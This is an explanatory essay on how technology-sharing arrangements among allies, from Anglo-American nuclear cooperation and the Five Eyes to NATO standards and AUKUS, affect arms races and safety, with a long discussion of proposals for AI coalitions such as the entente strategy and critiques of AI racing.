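# Technology sharing among allies: its effects on arms races and safety standards

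## What allies share, and what is in dispute

Allied states give one another military technology, technical knowledge and intelligence that they keep from everyone else. Some of this sharing is a single sale or favour, but much of it runs for decades under a technology-sharing arrangement, a standing agreement to share these things only among its members. The members usually want to keep what they share from a particular competitor, the excluded rival, and this is often a major reason for the arrangement.

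People have argued since the 1940s about whether sharing technology with allies makes anyone safer. It might teach partners to handle dangerous technology with care, but it might also frighten excluded rivals into building faster. Most of the evidence comes from four arrangements: Anglo-American nuclear cooperation, the signals-intelligence pact that became the Five Eyes, NATO's work on common standards, and AUKUS, the partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. These arrangements differ a good deal in what is shared and how tightly they bind the recipient.

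### Four arrangements

Nuclear cooperation has only two members, the United States and Britain. It began informally in 1940, when a British scientific mission under the chemist Henry Tizard took radar secrets to Washington and some of its members discussed uranium with American physicists. Roosevelt and Churchill formalized it in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which pooled the two countries' work on the atomic bomb. Congress shut Britain out with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 restored cooperation. The two countries now exchange submarine propulsion technology, atomic information and nuclear material, and the United States also sends Britain non-nuclear components, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*. They do not exchange finished weapons. Even close allies such as France are outside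 the arrangement. When a member of the House of Lords raised France at the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), a hearing with defence officials, the ministry's nuclear strategy director, Joe Pitt-Rashid, replied that Washington and Paris had some high-level dialogue but nothing of the same depth. Each side must keep protecting what it has received even if the agreement ends. This obligation is less likely to matter now that the latest amendment, the *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom* that entered into force in November 2024, has removed the last expiry date.

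The signals-intelligence pact covers intercepted communications and codebreaking. Britain and the United States signed it after several wartime deals between their codebreakers, and the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* dates it to 5 March 1946. Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time* records that Canada joined in 1948 and Australia in 1956. New Zealand is the fifth member. Each side promised to supply its intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", according to the text quoted in Newsday's *Details of cold war intelligence pact published*. The *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), an agreed draft from that November, sets out how the exchange would work. The two parties would share raw traffic, decrypts, translations and the methods behind them. Either could withhold a method if its special interests required,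 but it had to tell the other and describe the method well enough to convey its significance. Both had to follow identical security regulations. Neither could deal with a third party on these matters without the other's consent, or reveal that the agreement existed, and either could leave by giving notice.

The draft treated the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth, as neither parties nor third parties, and their agencies could take part if they accepted the same rules. Other arrangements of the time were stricter. An Anglo-American agreement on military information, which officials approved in August 1948 and the U.S. State Department's historical papers preserve, counted Britain, the Dominions and India as separate nations.

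NATO standardization has the most members, all 32 allies, and the weakest controls. Allies mostly share rules and specifications, which NATO's *Standardization* (2022) describes as covering everything from ammunition sizes to rail gauges. They usually do this through a STANAG, a standardization agreement that members ratify and then implement nationally. NATO (2017) counted more than 1,200 of them. These agreements place very few obligations on the recipient. Under the NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022), allies agree voluntarily and may accept a standard only in part or with reservations. They may even ratify one without implementing it if they lack the prerequisites, according to a note in Militerm's *standardimisleping* (2025), an entry in Estonia's database of defence terms. NATO standardization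 also does little to exclude outsiders. The directive calls for documents without classification markings wherever possible, with the secret parts in separate supplements, so a Russian engineer can read a fair amount of the material. It also lets partner countries outside the alliance adopt many of the standards. NATO standardization therefore only half fits the definition of a technology-sharing arrangement.

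AUKUS dates from September 2021. Its first pillar is to give Australia submarines with nuclear reactors and conventional weapons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AUKUS Explained*, the United States plans to sell Australia three to five Virginia-class boats in the early 2030s, and a later class will combine British design with American technology. The second pillar covers other advanced technology. Its eight lines of effort, listed in an American statute (text at congress.wiki), include undersea systems, quantum technologies, hypersonic weapons, and artificial intelligence and autonomy. China is the excluded rival, though the three governments rarely say so directly; the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS and Indo-Pacific Security* (2025) attributes that reading to some experts and members of Congress. Australia accepts tight conditions on the reactors. It is to get them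 as sealed units, with fuel for the life of the boat, and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for them. For other technology, the members have lifted many of the export-licence requirements between them, and they have considered Canada, New Zealand and South Korea as partners in the second pillar, as the trade publication GovConExec reported. The United States eased its own licensing only after judging that its partners' export controls were comparable to its own. This is conditional access, in which the recipient must meet the giver's safety or security requirements before it receives the technology.

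| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1940 | The Tizard mission takes British military secrets to Washington |
| 1943 | British and American codebreakers sign their first agreements; Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement |
| 1946 | Britain and the United States sign the signals-intelligence pact; Congress ends nuclear sharing |
| 1951 | NATO's first standardization office opens in London |
| 1958 | The Mutual Defence Agreement restores nuclear sharing |
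| 2021 | Australia, Britain and the United States announce AUKUS |
| 2024 | London and Washington make the whole 1958 agreement permanent |
| 2026 | AUKUS members exercise with uncrewed undersea vehicles off San Diego |

### Standards and arms races

The word "standard" is ambiguous in this debate. NATO's definition covers any consensus document that lays down rules "for common and repeated use", whatever their purpose, but the purpose of the rules matters most when judging safety.

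A safety standard is a rule or practice that lowers the chance of accident or unintended harm. NATO, for example, has a standard for emergency markings on the outside and inside of aircraft, which help rescue crews find the way in after a crash. Adopting it would save lives even in an air force that never flew with an ally, and the standard contains nothing secret.

A security standard guards against theft, espionage or unauthorized use. One example is the General Security Agreement that Britain and the United States concluded in 1961. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes its central rule, under which a government that receives classified information must protect it at least as well as the government that supplied it. The rule applies whatever the information is, so drawings of a badly designed reactor get the same protection as drawings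 of a good one. Security can even work against safety. The agreement also forbids the recipient to pass information to a third government without consent, and Privacy International points out that governments have read rules of this type as keeping shared intelligence from their own oversight bodies, whose job is to catch mistakes.

Allies also share interoperability standards, which let their equipment and forces work together but don't necessarily make them safer. For example, the stated aim of NATO's *Small Arms Ammunition (7.62 mm.)* (1976) was a common rifle cartridge design, so that one army's rounds would work in another's weapons on the battlefield. A common cartridge does nothing to stop a tired soldier from firing by accident. Interoperability standards can still include some safety requirements, because a round that injures the person firing it is no use to any army. Slides on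 NATO ammunition testing from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, list "safety of gunner" among the requirements for interchangeable ammunition, alongside proper function and adequate effect on the target.

An ally can adopt hundreds of common standards and be no less accident-prone than before. Counting agreements shows how closely the allies work together, but judging whether they have become safer requires looking at what the agreements cover.

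The other term that needs care is "arms race", which means two or more states building up military capability faster than they otherwise would because of each other's build-up. Rising budgets on both sides are not enough to make an arms race. Australia would have had to replace its ageing Collins-class submarines at some point even if China had no navy. Only the extra or earlier purchases it makes because of Chinese forces can count towards a race, and only if China is also responding to Australia and its allies. Two states with shrinking budgets could also be in an arms race if each would have cut more without the other.

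### The missing comparison

The main difficulty with that definition is the word "otherwise". Knowing what a technology-sharing arrangement did requires comparing the world with it to a world without it, and nobody observes that counterfactual. Nobody sees what the excluded rival would have built if the allies had shared nothing, or what the ally would have done. The ally might have gone without the technology, or it might have built its own version, perhaps a more dangerous one.

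Even people inside an arrangement struggle to measure its effects. At the 2024 hearing, Lord Boateng asked whether Britain's benefit from the nuclear agreement was quantifiable. Pitt-Rashid was sure that the agreement had saved a lot of money, but he couldn't give a figure because the saving consisted of "all the things that we did not have to do". The question concerned cost, which is easier to count than safety, and his own ministry, whose files he could open. The corresponding question about a rival's ministry is much harder to answer.

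The debate on AUKUS has the same gap. *Undersea power* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether Australia will be more able to shape its surroundings than it would have been without the partnership, which seems the right test. It recommends publishing a capability report so that Parliament can judge, but such a report can describe Australia only as a member of AUKUS. Planning documents might have supplied a baseline if the governments had worked through other options first. The Congressional Research Service found little sign that they had, according to Defense Daily's *CRS Report Says ‘Little Indication’ Alternatives To AUKUS Were Examined*.

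AUKUS also has few results to compare so far. In October 2026, Australia's defence minister maintained that the submarines were on track for the early 2030s (The Jakarta Post, *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says*, 2026). The second pillar is further along in that Australia has prepared new payloads for its uncrewed undersea vehicles, some of them for the San Diego exercise. The Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) called that exercise a milestone. In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros argues that trials alone are not enough, and that the pillar should count as a success only when it gives militaries working equipment.

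Timing also makes it hard to tell whether sharing drives a rival to arm, because states share most freely when a rival already frightens them, and such a rival is usually arming for reasons of its own. If China builds more submarines after 2021, AUKUS may be part of the reason, but China's growing forces helped bring AUKUS about and might have kept growing without it. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, since a rival can respond only to what it knows or suspects. London and Washington did not publish the 1946 pact until 2010, although its existence had leaked long before.

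Historians can look for cases that come close to a comparison between sharing and not sharing. A cut-off is probably the best of these, because it shows the same ally first with access and then without it. Britain after 1946 is the obvious example. A rival's archives also help where they are open, since they may record the reasons for its leaders' arms decisions. Neither kind of evidence is close to a controlled experiment, and with only four main arrangements to study, one unusual case can skew the conclusions.

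### The dispute, and why AI is an awkward fit

Some argue that sharing improves safety, because partners learn careful practice along with the technology and a coalition that is well ahead has time to slow down and check its work. Others argue that sharing drives racing, because a rival that sees the coalition pulling ahead, and knows it will get none of the technology, spends more and checks less. A third view is that allies should share safety technology with their rivals too, whatever they do with the rest. Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact: whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful or just faster, whether excluded rivals speed up, what allies do when the supplier cuts them off, and whether partners adopt the developers' safety practices when they receive the technology. The answers don't map neatly onto the three views. For example, someone could accept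 that rivals speed up and still favour sharing, because they think the partners would otherwise have built the same technology alone and built it worse.

Artificial intelligence doesn't fit the older pattern well. Governments owned the bomb designs and the decrypted messages, so they could decide between themselves who got them. But private companies own the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and sell access across borders. A government that wants an ally to have such a model, or wants to keep one from a rival, has to work through the company by contract, persuasion or law. The AI work under AUKUS is closer to the older pattern because the three governments deal with one another directly.

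Trained AI models are also easier to copy than reactors. A country that steals a reactor design is still years from having a reactor, because it needs fuel, factories and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and that documents alone cannot convey. A trained model is a file that costs a great deal to produce but almost nothing to copy, so a thief with enough computing power can put it to use quickly. This makes security standards more important, because one careless partner could let the whole model be stolen. A company can instead let an ally use a model over the internet without handing over the file, which reduces the risk of theft but leaves the ally dependent on a supplier that can cut off access. Some safety work is also easy to copy. Tests for dangerous behaviour can be shared with an ally or a rival at almost no cost, though running them well may still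 take people who have done it before.

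## The case that sharing with allies spreads safety

People who favour sharing usually assume that a capable ally will get a dangerous technology sooner or later, with or without help. If it gets the technology from an experienced developer, it can also get the developer's rules, training and test results. If it builds alone, it has to work these out for itself, probably in a hurry. The case rests on four mechanisms:

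1. **Conditional access:** the ally adopts the giver's safety rules in order to get the technology.
2. **Joint work:** the ally's staff pick up tacit knowledge about safe handling from the developer's staff.
3. **A wider lead:** the allies pool money, talent and factories and pull further ahead of their rivals, which leaves time for caution.
4. **No separate programme:** an ally that already has access has less reason to rush out a version of its own.

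Someone can believe one of these claims and doubt the rest. For example, evidence that conditions on sharing change an ally's rules doesn't show whether a coalition with a big lead would slow down.

### Four proposals for AI

*Agile Alliances* (2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this argument to AI early on. It is now mainly of historical interest, because it came out before ChatGPT and focused mainly on China and Russia's exports of surveillance and censorship tools. CSET recommended ten initiatives, none of which involved giving an ally a powerful model. The United States and its allies would pool non-sensitive government data such as weather records, fund joint research, bring their AI researchers together, and agree on common standards for the safety and security of military AI. They would also use export controls to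 keep China dependent on imported AI chips.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay he self-published in June 2024. He expected the US government to take charge of American AI development by 2027 or 2028 and to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, as a defence project. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he proposed sharing at two levels. At the first, a tight alliance of democracies would develop superintelligence together, modelled on the Quebec Agreement. It would include Britain for the AI company DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry.

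Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, a wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, would receive only the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The alliance would also promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on applications with military uses. Aschenbrenner compares this offer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. He seems not to have revised the proposal since. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the essay's forecasts and found that no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed by May 2026.

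The Quebec Agreement is an odd model for a lasting partnership, because Congress shut Britain out three years later. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield treats the same wartime project as a warning. Belfield points out that Britain and Canada mostly contributed research and some scientists, had no say in decisions, and did not get the bomb after the war.

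He proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and the big Western AI and chip companies would jointly pay for the largest training runs. The allies would include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which puts partner countries in three tiers that reflect how much each pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American guard, and Washington would probably make the final decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies who disliked a decision could object or leave.

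Belfield compared this arrangement with a purely private project and a purely American one. He ranked it first for safety, second for security and last for feasibility, based on his own judgement rather than measurements. He posted the paper in July 2025 with its original date of September 2024, so he had probably not changed it much.

The best-known proposal is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He took the name from a forthcoming paper by the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries if they supported its strategy to promote democracy. That condition is political, and in the passage on the entente Amodei doesn't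 require anyone to adopt a safety rule.

Amodei has since restated the idea twice, and most of the safety argument is in the later versions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that a lead would give democracies time to build AI more carefully, but warns that democratic governments could also abuse it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposes more specific terms. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment, and coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks so that companies face compatible standards. Newcomers would have to meet the coalition's standards, and all members would have to reject AI-powered repression, though each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Max Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls the original strategy fundamentally flawed, and Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*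 (2026) questions the latest version.

### Rules in exchange for access

Belfield gives the most detailed plan for conditional access. Each country would first require its AI companies to notify the government before a very large training run, protect the model from theft, accept audits of their data centres, and pass independent tests before release. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would then check that the country's rules met a common standard. Countries that failed could not import the most advanced chips.

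To stop them from getting the chips anyway, the supplying countries would give each chip a unique identity, record every sale and audit a random sample of buyers. Later chips could contain a device that slows or stops them unless another party regularly renews their permission to run with a cryptographic signature.

Attaching safety conditions to chip exports could work because so few companies can make the chips. A country that dislikes the conditions cannot get hardware of the same quality elsewhere, at least for now. But the recipient must want the chips more than it minds the rules, the supplier must be able to check that the recipient follows the rules and doesn't just complete the paperwork, and the rules must actually reduce accidents. The supplier must also be willing to refuse an ally, which is probably the hardest part, because it loses money and goodwill immediately, while any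 gain in safety is uncertain and comes later.

The Gulf states are a useful test of conditional access. In 2024 Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent his condition, because they had no effective rules for frontier AI. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorized sales of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, an Emirati company, and HUMAIN, a Saudi one, according to Dubach. If either country wrote serious safety rules to get the chips, that would be good evidence for conditional access. If Washington demanded only protection against theft and diversion, that would be evidence against it, because those are security standards rather than safety standards. Conditional access also fails if recipients don't follow the rules they adopt, or if they turn to a supplier that asks for less.

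### Learning by working together

The AI proposals contain little about tacit knowledge. CSET came closest to addressing it, with plans for workshops, researcher networks and joint research on ways to verify complex control systems. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei hopes that regulators in the coalition will "learn from each other how to best measure and mitigate these risks". Belfield expects a joint project to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much computing power and which data it will use. They would probably see risk assessments too. This information would be useful, but they would receive it as documents.

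An ally gains know-how only if its own people do the work, including the parts on which safety depends. Belfield's security plans may prevent this. He notes that many government facilities employ only citizens, and that some require staff to have been born in the country. If the American clusters followed such rules strictly, a British engineer could not work there and Britain would get only the documents.

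The developer also needs good safety habits to pass on. Aschenbrenner doubted that the AI companies had them, writing that they had not shown "the competence, trustworthiness, or seriousness" that their work required. He wanted the government to step in partly for this reason, though he wasn't confident that it would do better.

Joint work also makes the ally better at building the technology, because an engineer who learns to run a large training job safely also learns to run one. Joint work therefore helps only if the gain in care outweighs the gain in capability. The case for it would be weaker if allies who had worked alongside the developer for years had no better procedures or accident records than similar countries that had only received documents, and weaker still if those allies had kept the techniques that improve performance and dropped the checks.

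### Time bought with a lead

Aschenbrenner relies most on the allies' lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of his essay, he dismisses a safety treaty with China as fanciful. He thinks the main hope, perhaps the only one, is that "an alliance of democracies has a healthy lead over adversarial powers". The alliance could then "cash in" part of that lead by pausing for six months at a critical moment, or by moving much of its computing power from making models more capable to making them controllable. A six-month pause would leave an alliance with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but it would put one with a two-month lead four months behind, and he expects that alliance would not pause at all. In January 2026 Amodei made much the same argument, with a "buffer" that democracies could "spend" on being more careful.

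Amodei's buffer comes mostly from denying chips to China, and a country can deny technology to a rival without sharing any with its allies. If export controls have widened the American lead, that alone is not evidence that sharing did. But the United States can't enforce the controls by itself, because much of the supply chain is in allied countries, including the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Belfield argues that this gives allies leverage, since they could withhold their resources from an American project that excluded them. The United States would then be sharing technology in exchange for their cooperation, and the sharing would add to the lead only if allies would have refused to help for less.

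The coalition must also choose to use its lead for safety rather than military advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two could be militarily decisive, and the entente of 2024 was meant to achieve military superiority. Each month the coalition spends on caution shortens that advantage by a month. Companies inside the coalition would also still compete with one another, however far behind China was. Amodei wants a common legal framework to restrain them, but he concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected even simple measures because there is so much money to be made.

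Theft could suddenly end the lead. Belfield accepts that an allied project would be less secure than a purely American one, but thinks strict controls could reduce the difference.

The clearest evidence against this mechanism would be a leader that knew it was comfortably ahead and still kept going at full speed. The mechanism would also fail if rivals sped up enough to cancel the lead, or if the lead ran out before the safety work was done. Amodei expects to delay autocracies by a few years at most, because after that they will make their own chips. Researchers have used formal models to study how the size of a lead affects caution.

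### The programme an ally doesn't build

Belfield thinks excluded allies might build their own AI project. This is plausible, since Britain built its own atomic bomb after Congress cut off its access to American nuclear research. An allied project could combine chipmaking from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. When Belfield wrote, the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have been a start. He mainly worries that such a project would slow the American one, but it could also reduce safety, because the second project would be less experienced and trying to catch up, and would put pressure on the first.

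This mechanism works only on allies that could develop the capability alone. Belfield doubts that the excluded allies could, because those in East Asia depend on the United States for their defence against China. If he is right, giving them access would prevent very little independent development. The mechanism also works only if the ally wants the capability itself, because a government that wants prestige or independence from Washington will not be satisfied with a share of someone else's project.

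Access also has to be dependable. Amodei published his latest plan for a coalition on 11 June 2026. The next day, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The suspension gave allies a new reason to want their own models.

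Conditional access can weaken this effect. A condition has force only if the ally believes the supplier might cut it off, and that belief gives the ally a reason to build its own programme. Belfield's enforcement device would make the problem worse, since few governments would be happy to rely on chips that another country could switch off. The two mechanisms can probably coexist if the supplier is known to cut allies off only for breaking safety rules they agreed to in advance. If it also cuts them off over trade disputes or changes of government, allies have more reason to build their own programmes and less reason to follow the safety rules.

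An ally that rushed to build its own version despite having full and reliable access would be evidence against the idea that access prevents hurried programmes. So would an ally that lacked access but built its version as carefully as the original developer, because preventing that programme would not have made anyone safer.

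## The case that sharing with allies drives racing

The case for sharing mostly concerns effects within a coalition, while critics worry more about the state left outside, which sees its competitors pool their best technology and has to decide how to respond. The physicist Niels Bohr raised this worry in 1944, when he warned Churchill and Roosevelt that keeping the atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union could start an arms race.

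### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state takes steps to protect itself, those steps make another state less safe, and the second state's precautions then threaten the first, although neither wants war.

A technology bloc can set off a race even if nobody is aggressive or foolish. Suppose several democracies that fear China pool their chips, researchers and AI models. They regard this as defensive, and they may well be right, but Chinese officials can't verify it. Even a sincere promise from today's leaders doesn't bind their successors, who will inherit the same capability. Wrongly trusting the coalition could leave China at its mercy, which the officials consider worse than wasting some money on unnecessary precautions. So they plan for the worst by spending more, concealing more and perhaps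 testing less. The coalition then sees a secretive rival building up quickly, decides that it was right to be afraid, and pools more.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, since a model that finds software flaws for a defender to fix can also find them for an attacker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing it was ahead. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Some analysts fear that it could locate a rival's missile submarines, while the political scientist James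 Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts.

### What a bloc adds

All of this could happen between two states with no allies. Critics who blame sharing therefore need reasons to think that a bloc makes the problem worse.

A bloc can make losing the race worse for its rivals. The entente Amodei proposed in 2024 aimed at "isolating our worst adversaries" until they gave up competing with democracies. A Chinese leader who read that might well conclude that second place meant submission. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show why this matters with a game between two states, each of which either pauses or races towards superintelligence. Based on expert surveys, they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The harm from losing control of the AI,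 *C*, is measured relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1.

Each state does better to pause when *C* is above a certain threshold, provided the other pauses too. Lowering *W* lowers that threshold, so a mutual pause can be stable even if governments fear catastrophe less. *W* rises if a coalition plans to dominate the loser and falls if it credibly promises the loser a decent share of the benefits. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China such a deal, but only once the United States was clearly going to win, and the offer would lower *W* only if Beijing believed it.

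Secrecy is another problem. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for Americans and Chinese to cooperate on safety research, and for the public to debate the risks. American and Chinese researchers are already partly separated. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke note in The Wire China that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. Washington has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Keeping chip designs from a rival has an obvious military purpose, but it is harder to see what a coalition gains by excluding the rival's safety researchers.

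Each ally can also become another lobby for continuing the race. Its companies win contracts, its ministers defend the cost to voters, and its armed forces plan around equipment that doesn't exist yet. A coalition leader who wanted to pause would have to persuade all of them. The leader can also press allies to stay away from the rival. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), US Vice President JD Vance cautioned European governments against "partnering with" authoritarian regimes. Still, there is little direct evidence that allies lobby to continue, and an ally might lobby to stop instead. Under Belfield's plan for a joint project, unhappy allies could object or leave.

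Finally, a secret is more likely to leak when more allies hold it. Suppose each holder has an independent 2% chance per year of losing it to a spy. Over ten years, the chance of a leak is about 18% with one holder and about 64% with five. Real partners aren't equally careful, and the least careful one adds the most risk. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who went to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Moscow details of the atomic bomb. A leak shortens the coalition's lead. However, this partly weakens the argument about stakes. If everyone expected spies to erase any lead within months, countries would gain less from winning the race and have less to fear from losing it.

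### Tegmark's suicide race

The best-known attack on the entente is Tegmark's October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, subtitled *The AGI Entente Delusion*. Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, argues that if the West pursues the entente, this "virtually guarantees that China will too", and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both lose massively if either one finishes. He calls the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks, a suicide race because researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

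Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could build as much controllable "tool AI" as they liked, but nobody could deploy AGI without a quantitative safety guarantee. He compares this guarantee to the requirement that jet engines have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. One reader complained that Tegmark had defined tool AI as controllable AI, so the proposal amounted to "build AI safely" without much detail on how.

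Most of the essay defends the claim about control. It offers very little support for the claim that China would follow, although the case against the entente depends on that claim too. In the essay's LessWrong comments, Tegmark adds that China's leaders seem more worried about extinction from AI than Western leaders are. This is in tension with his prediction, because greater worry should make them less willing to join a suicide race, unless they fear domination by the coalition even more.

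Another commenter objected that some people consider permanent authoritarian rule likelier than extinction, and might race to prevent it. Tegmark replied that building AGI would still be crazy for them without a convincing plan to control it. A third commenter put the crux in terms of probability:

P(permanent authoritarian rule) = P(permanent authoritarian rule, given that humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

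A dictator can rule through AI only if the AI obeys. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous a Chinese victory would be and still disagree about the entente, because only one of them thinks humans will probably keep control of AI. Amodei and Tegmark both accept that humans could lose control, but Amodei is more hopeful that they won't.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues give a more careful version of the argument, published in October 2026. It comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

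1. The first state to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, and rivals may act on this fear even if it is mistaken.
2. If the United States races for that advantage, China may feel compelled to race too.
3. The United States could lose the race.
4. Racing makes war more likely, because it speeds up the automation of warfare and leaves each side unsure of the balance of power.
5. Unsafe AI is quicker and easier to build than safe AI, so racers will be tempted to neglect safety, and a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger the winner as well as the loser.
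6. China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence.

Therefore, the United States should avoid provoking a race and should give priority to safety work, both alone and with others.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes much of the same case, arguing that the assumptions that might motivate a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has strong reason to stop its development, perhaps by force. Rendall and colleagues use this argument against Aschenbrenner, whose plan requires China to let the United States build it first. They also doubt that Washington would use a lead to improve safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

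The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that China isn't racing. If it is, American restraint might just mean losing, and someone would have to show that losing was better than the other dangers. The argument is also about American racing, so it counts against sharing with allies only if Beijing would see the sharing as part of a race. That seems likely for a joint superintelligence project but much less likely for a common set of safety tests.

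### Who says there is a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has done much of the work on whether China is racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he finds it plausible that AI will at some point give the leader a lasting advantage. He argues, however, that Beijing isn't pursuing one. He and Loke wrote that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the race to build it is between American companies.

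Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, looks at who has gained from the race story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The article also treats Amodei's entente as part of the race story. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded CSET and RAND, which it lists among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden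 administration's thinking about the race.

A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, so evidence about China matters more than evidence about motives. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. But the heads of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

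The evidence that China isn't racing is a problem for the critics of blocs. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and talk of a race began even earlier. If exclusion reliably drove rivals to race, a Chinese crash programme should probably have appeared by now. The critics can reply that Chinese leaders don't yet believe AGI is close and would respond quickly if they did. That could be right, but it makes the claim that exclusion drives racing hard to test, and "virtually guarantees" looks too strong.

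### Rivals that would race anyway

Supporters of the entente can reply that rivals will race whatever their opponents do. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has made a similar argument against a moratorium on superintelligence, according to Roussel and colleagues. It pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who in September 2025 announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investments. If China will race in any case, allies can gain the benefits of sharing without intensifying the race.

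In the model of Roussel and colleagues, however, racing is not a state's best move when the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the prize. Alibaba's plan is also weak evidence about the Chinese state, since a company has commercial reasons to want better AI. And a rival that is already racing can still speed up, so we would still need to know how much faster sharing makes it go. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* (2025) makes the general point that a bet that looks good in isolation can turn out badly once other actors react.

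### Allies that arm less

An alliance may lead its members to spend less on defence, although the argument so far assumes that it makes them stronger. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated deterrence as a public good. If one ally's forces deter an attack on the whole alliance, the other members are protected without paying for it. Let *Q* be the alliance's total defence, *c* the cost of one more unit, and *v*ᵢ(*Q*) the value ally *i* puts on that unit. Each ally stops buying when *v*ᵢ(*Q*) = *c*. The allies together would do best to continue until *v*₁(*Q*) + *v*₂(*Q*) + … = *c*, so they end up with less defence than is best for them as a group. The model also predicts that large members will carry a disproportionate share because they value the protection more. Olson and Zeckhauser found this pattern in NATO's figures for 1964, when bigger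 economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

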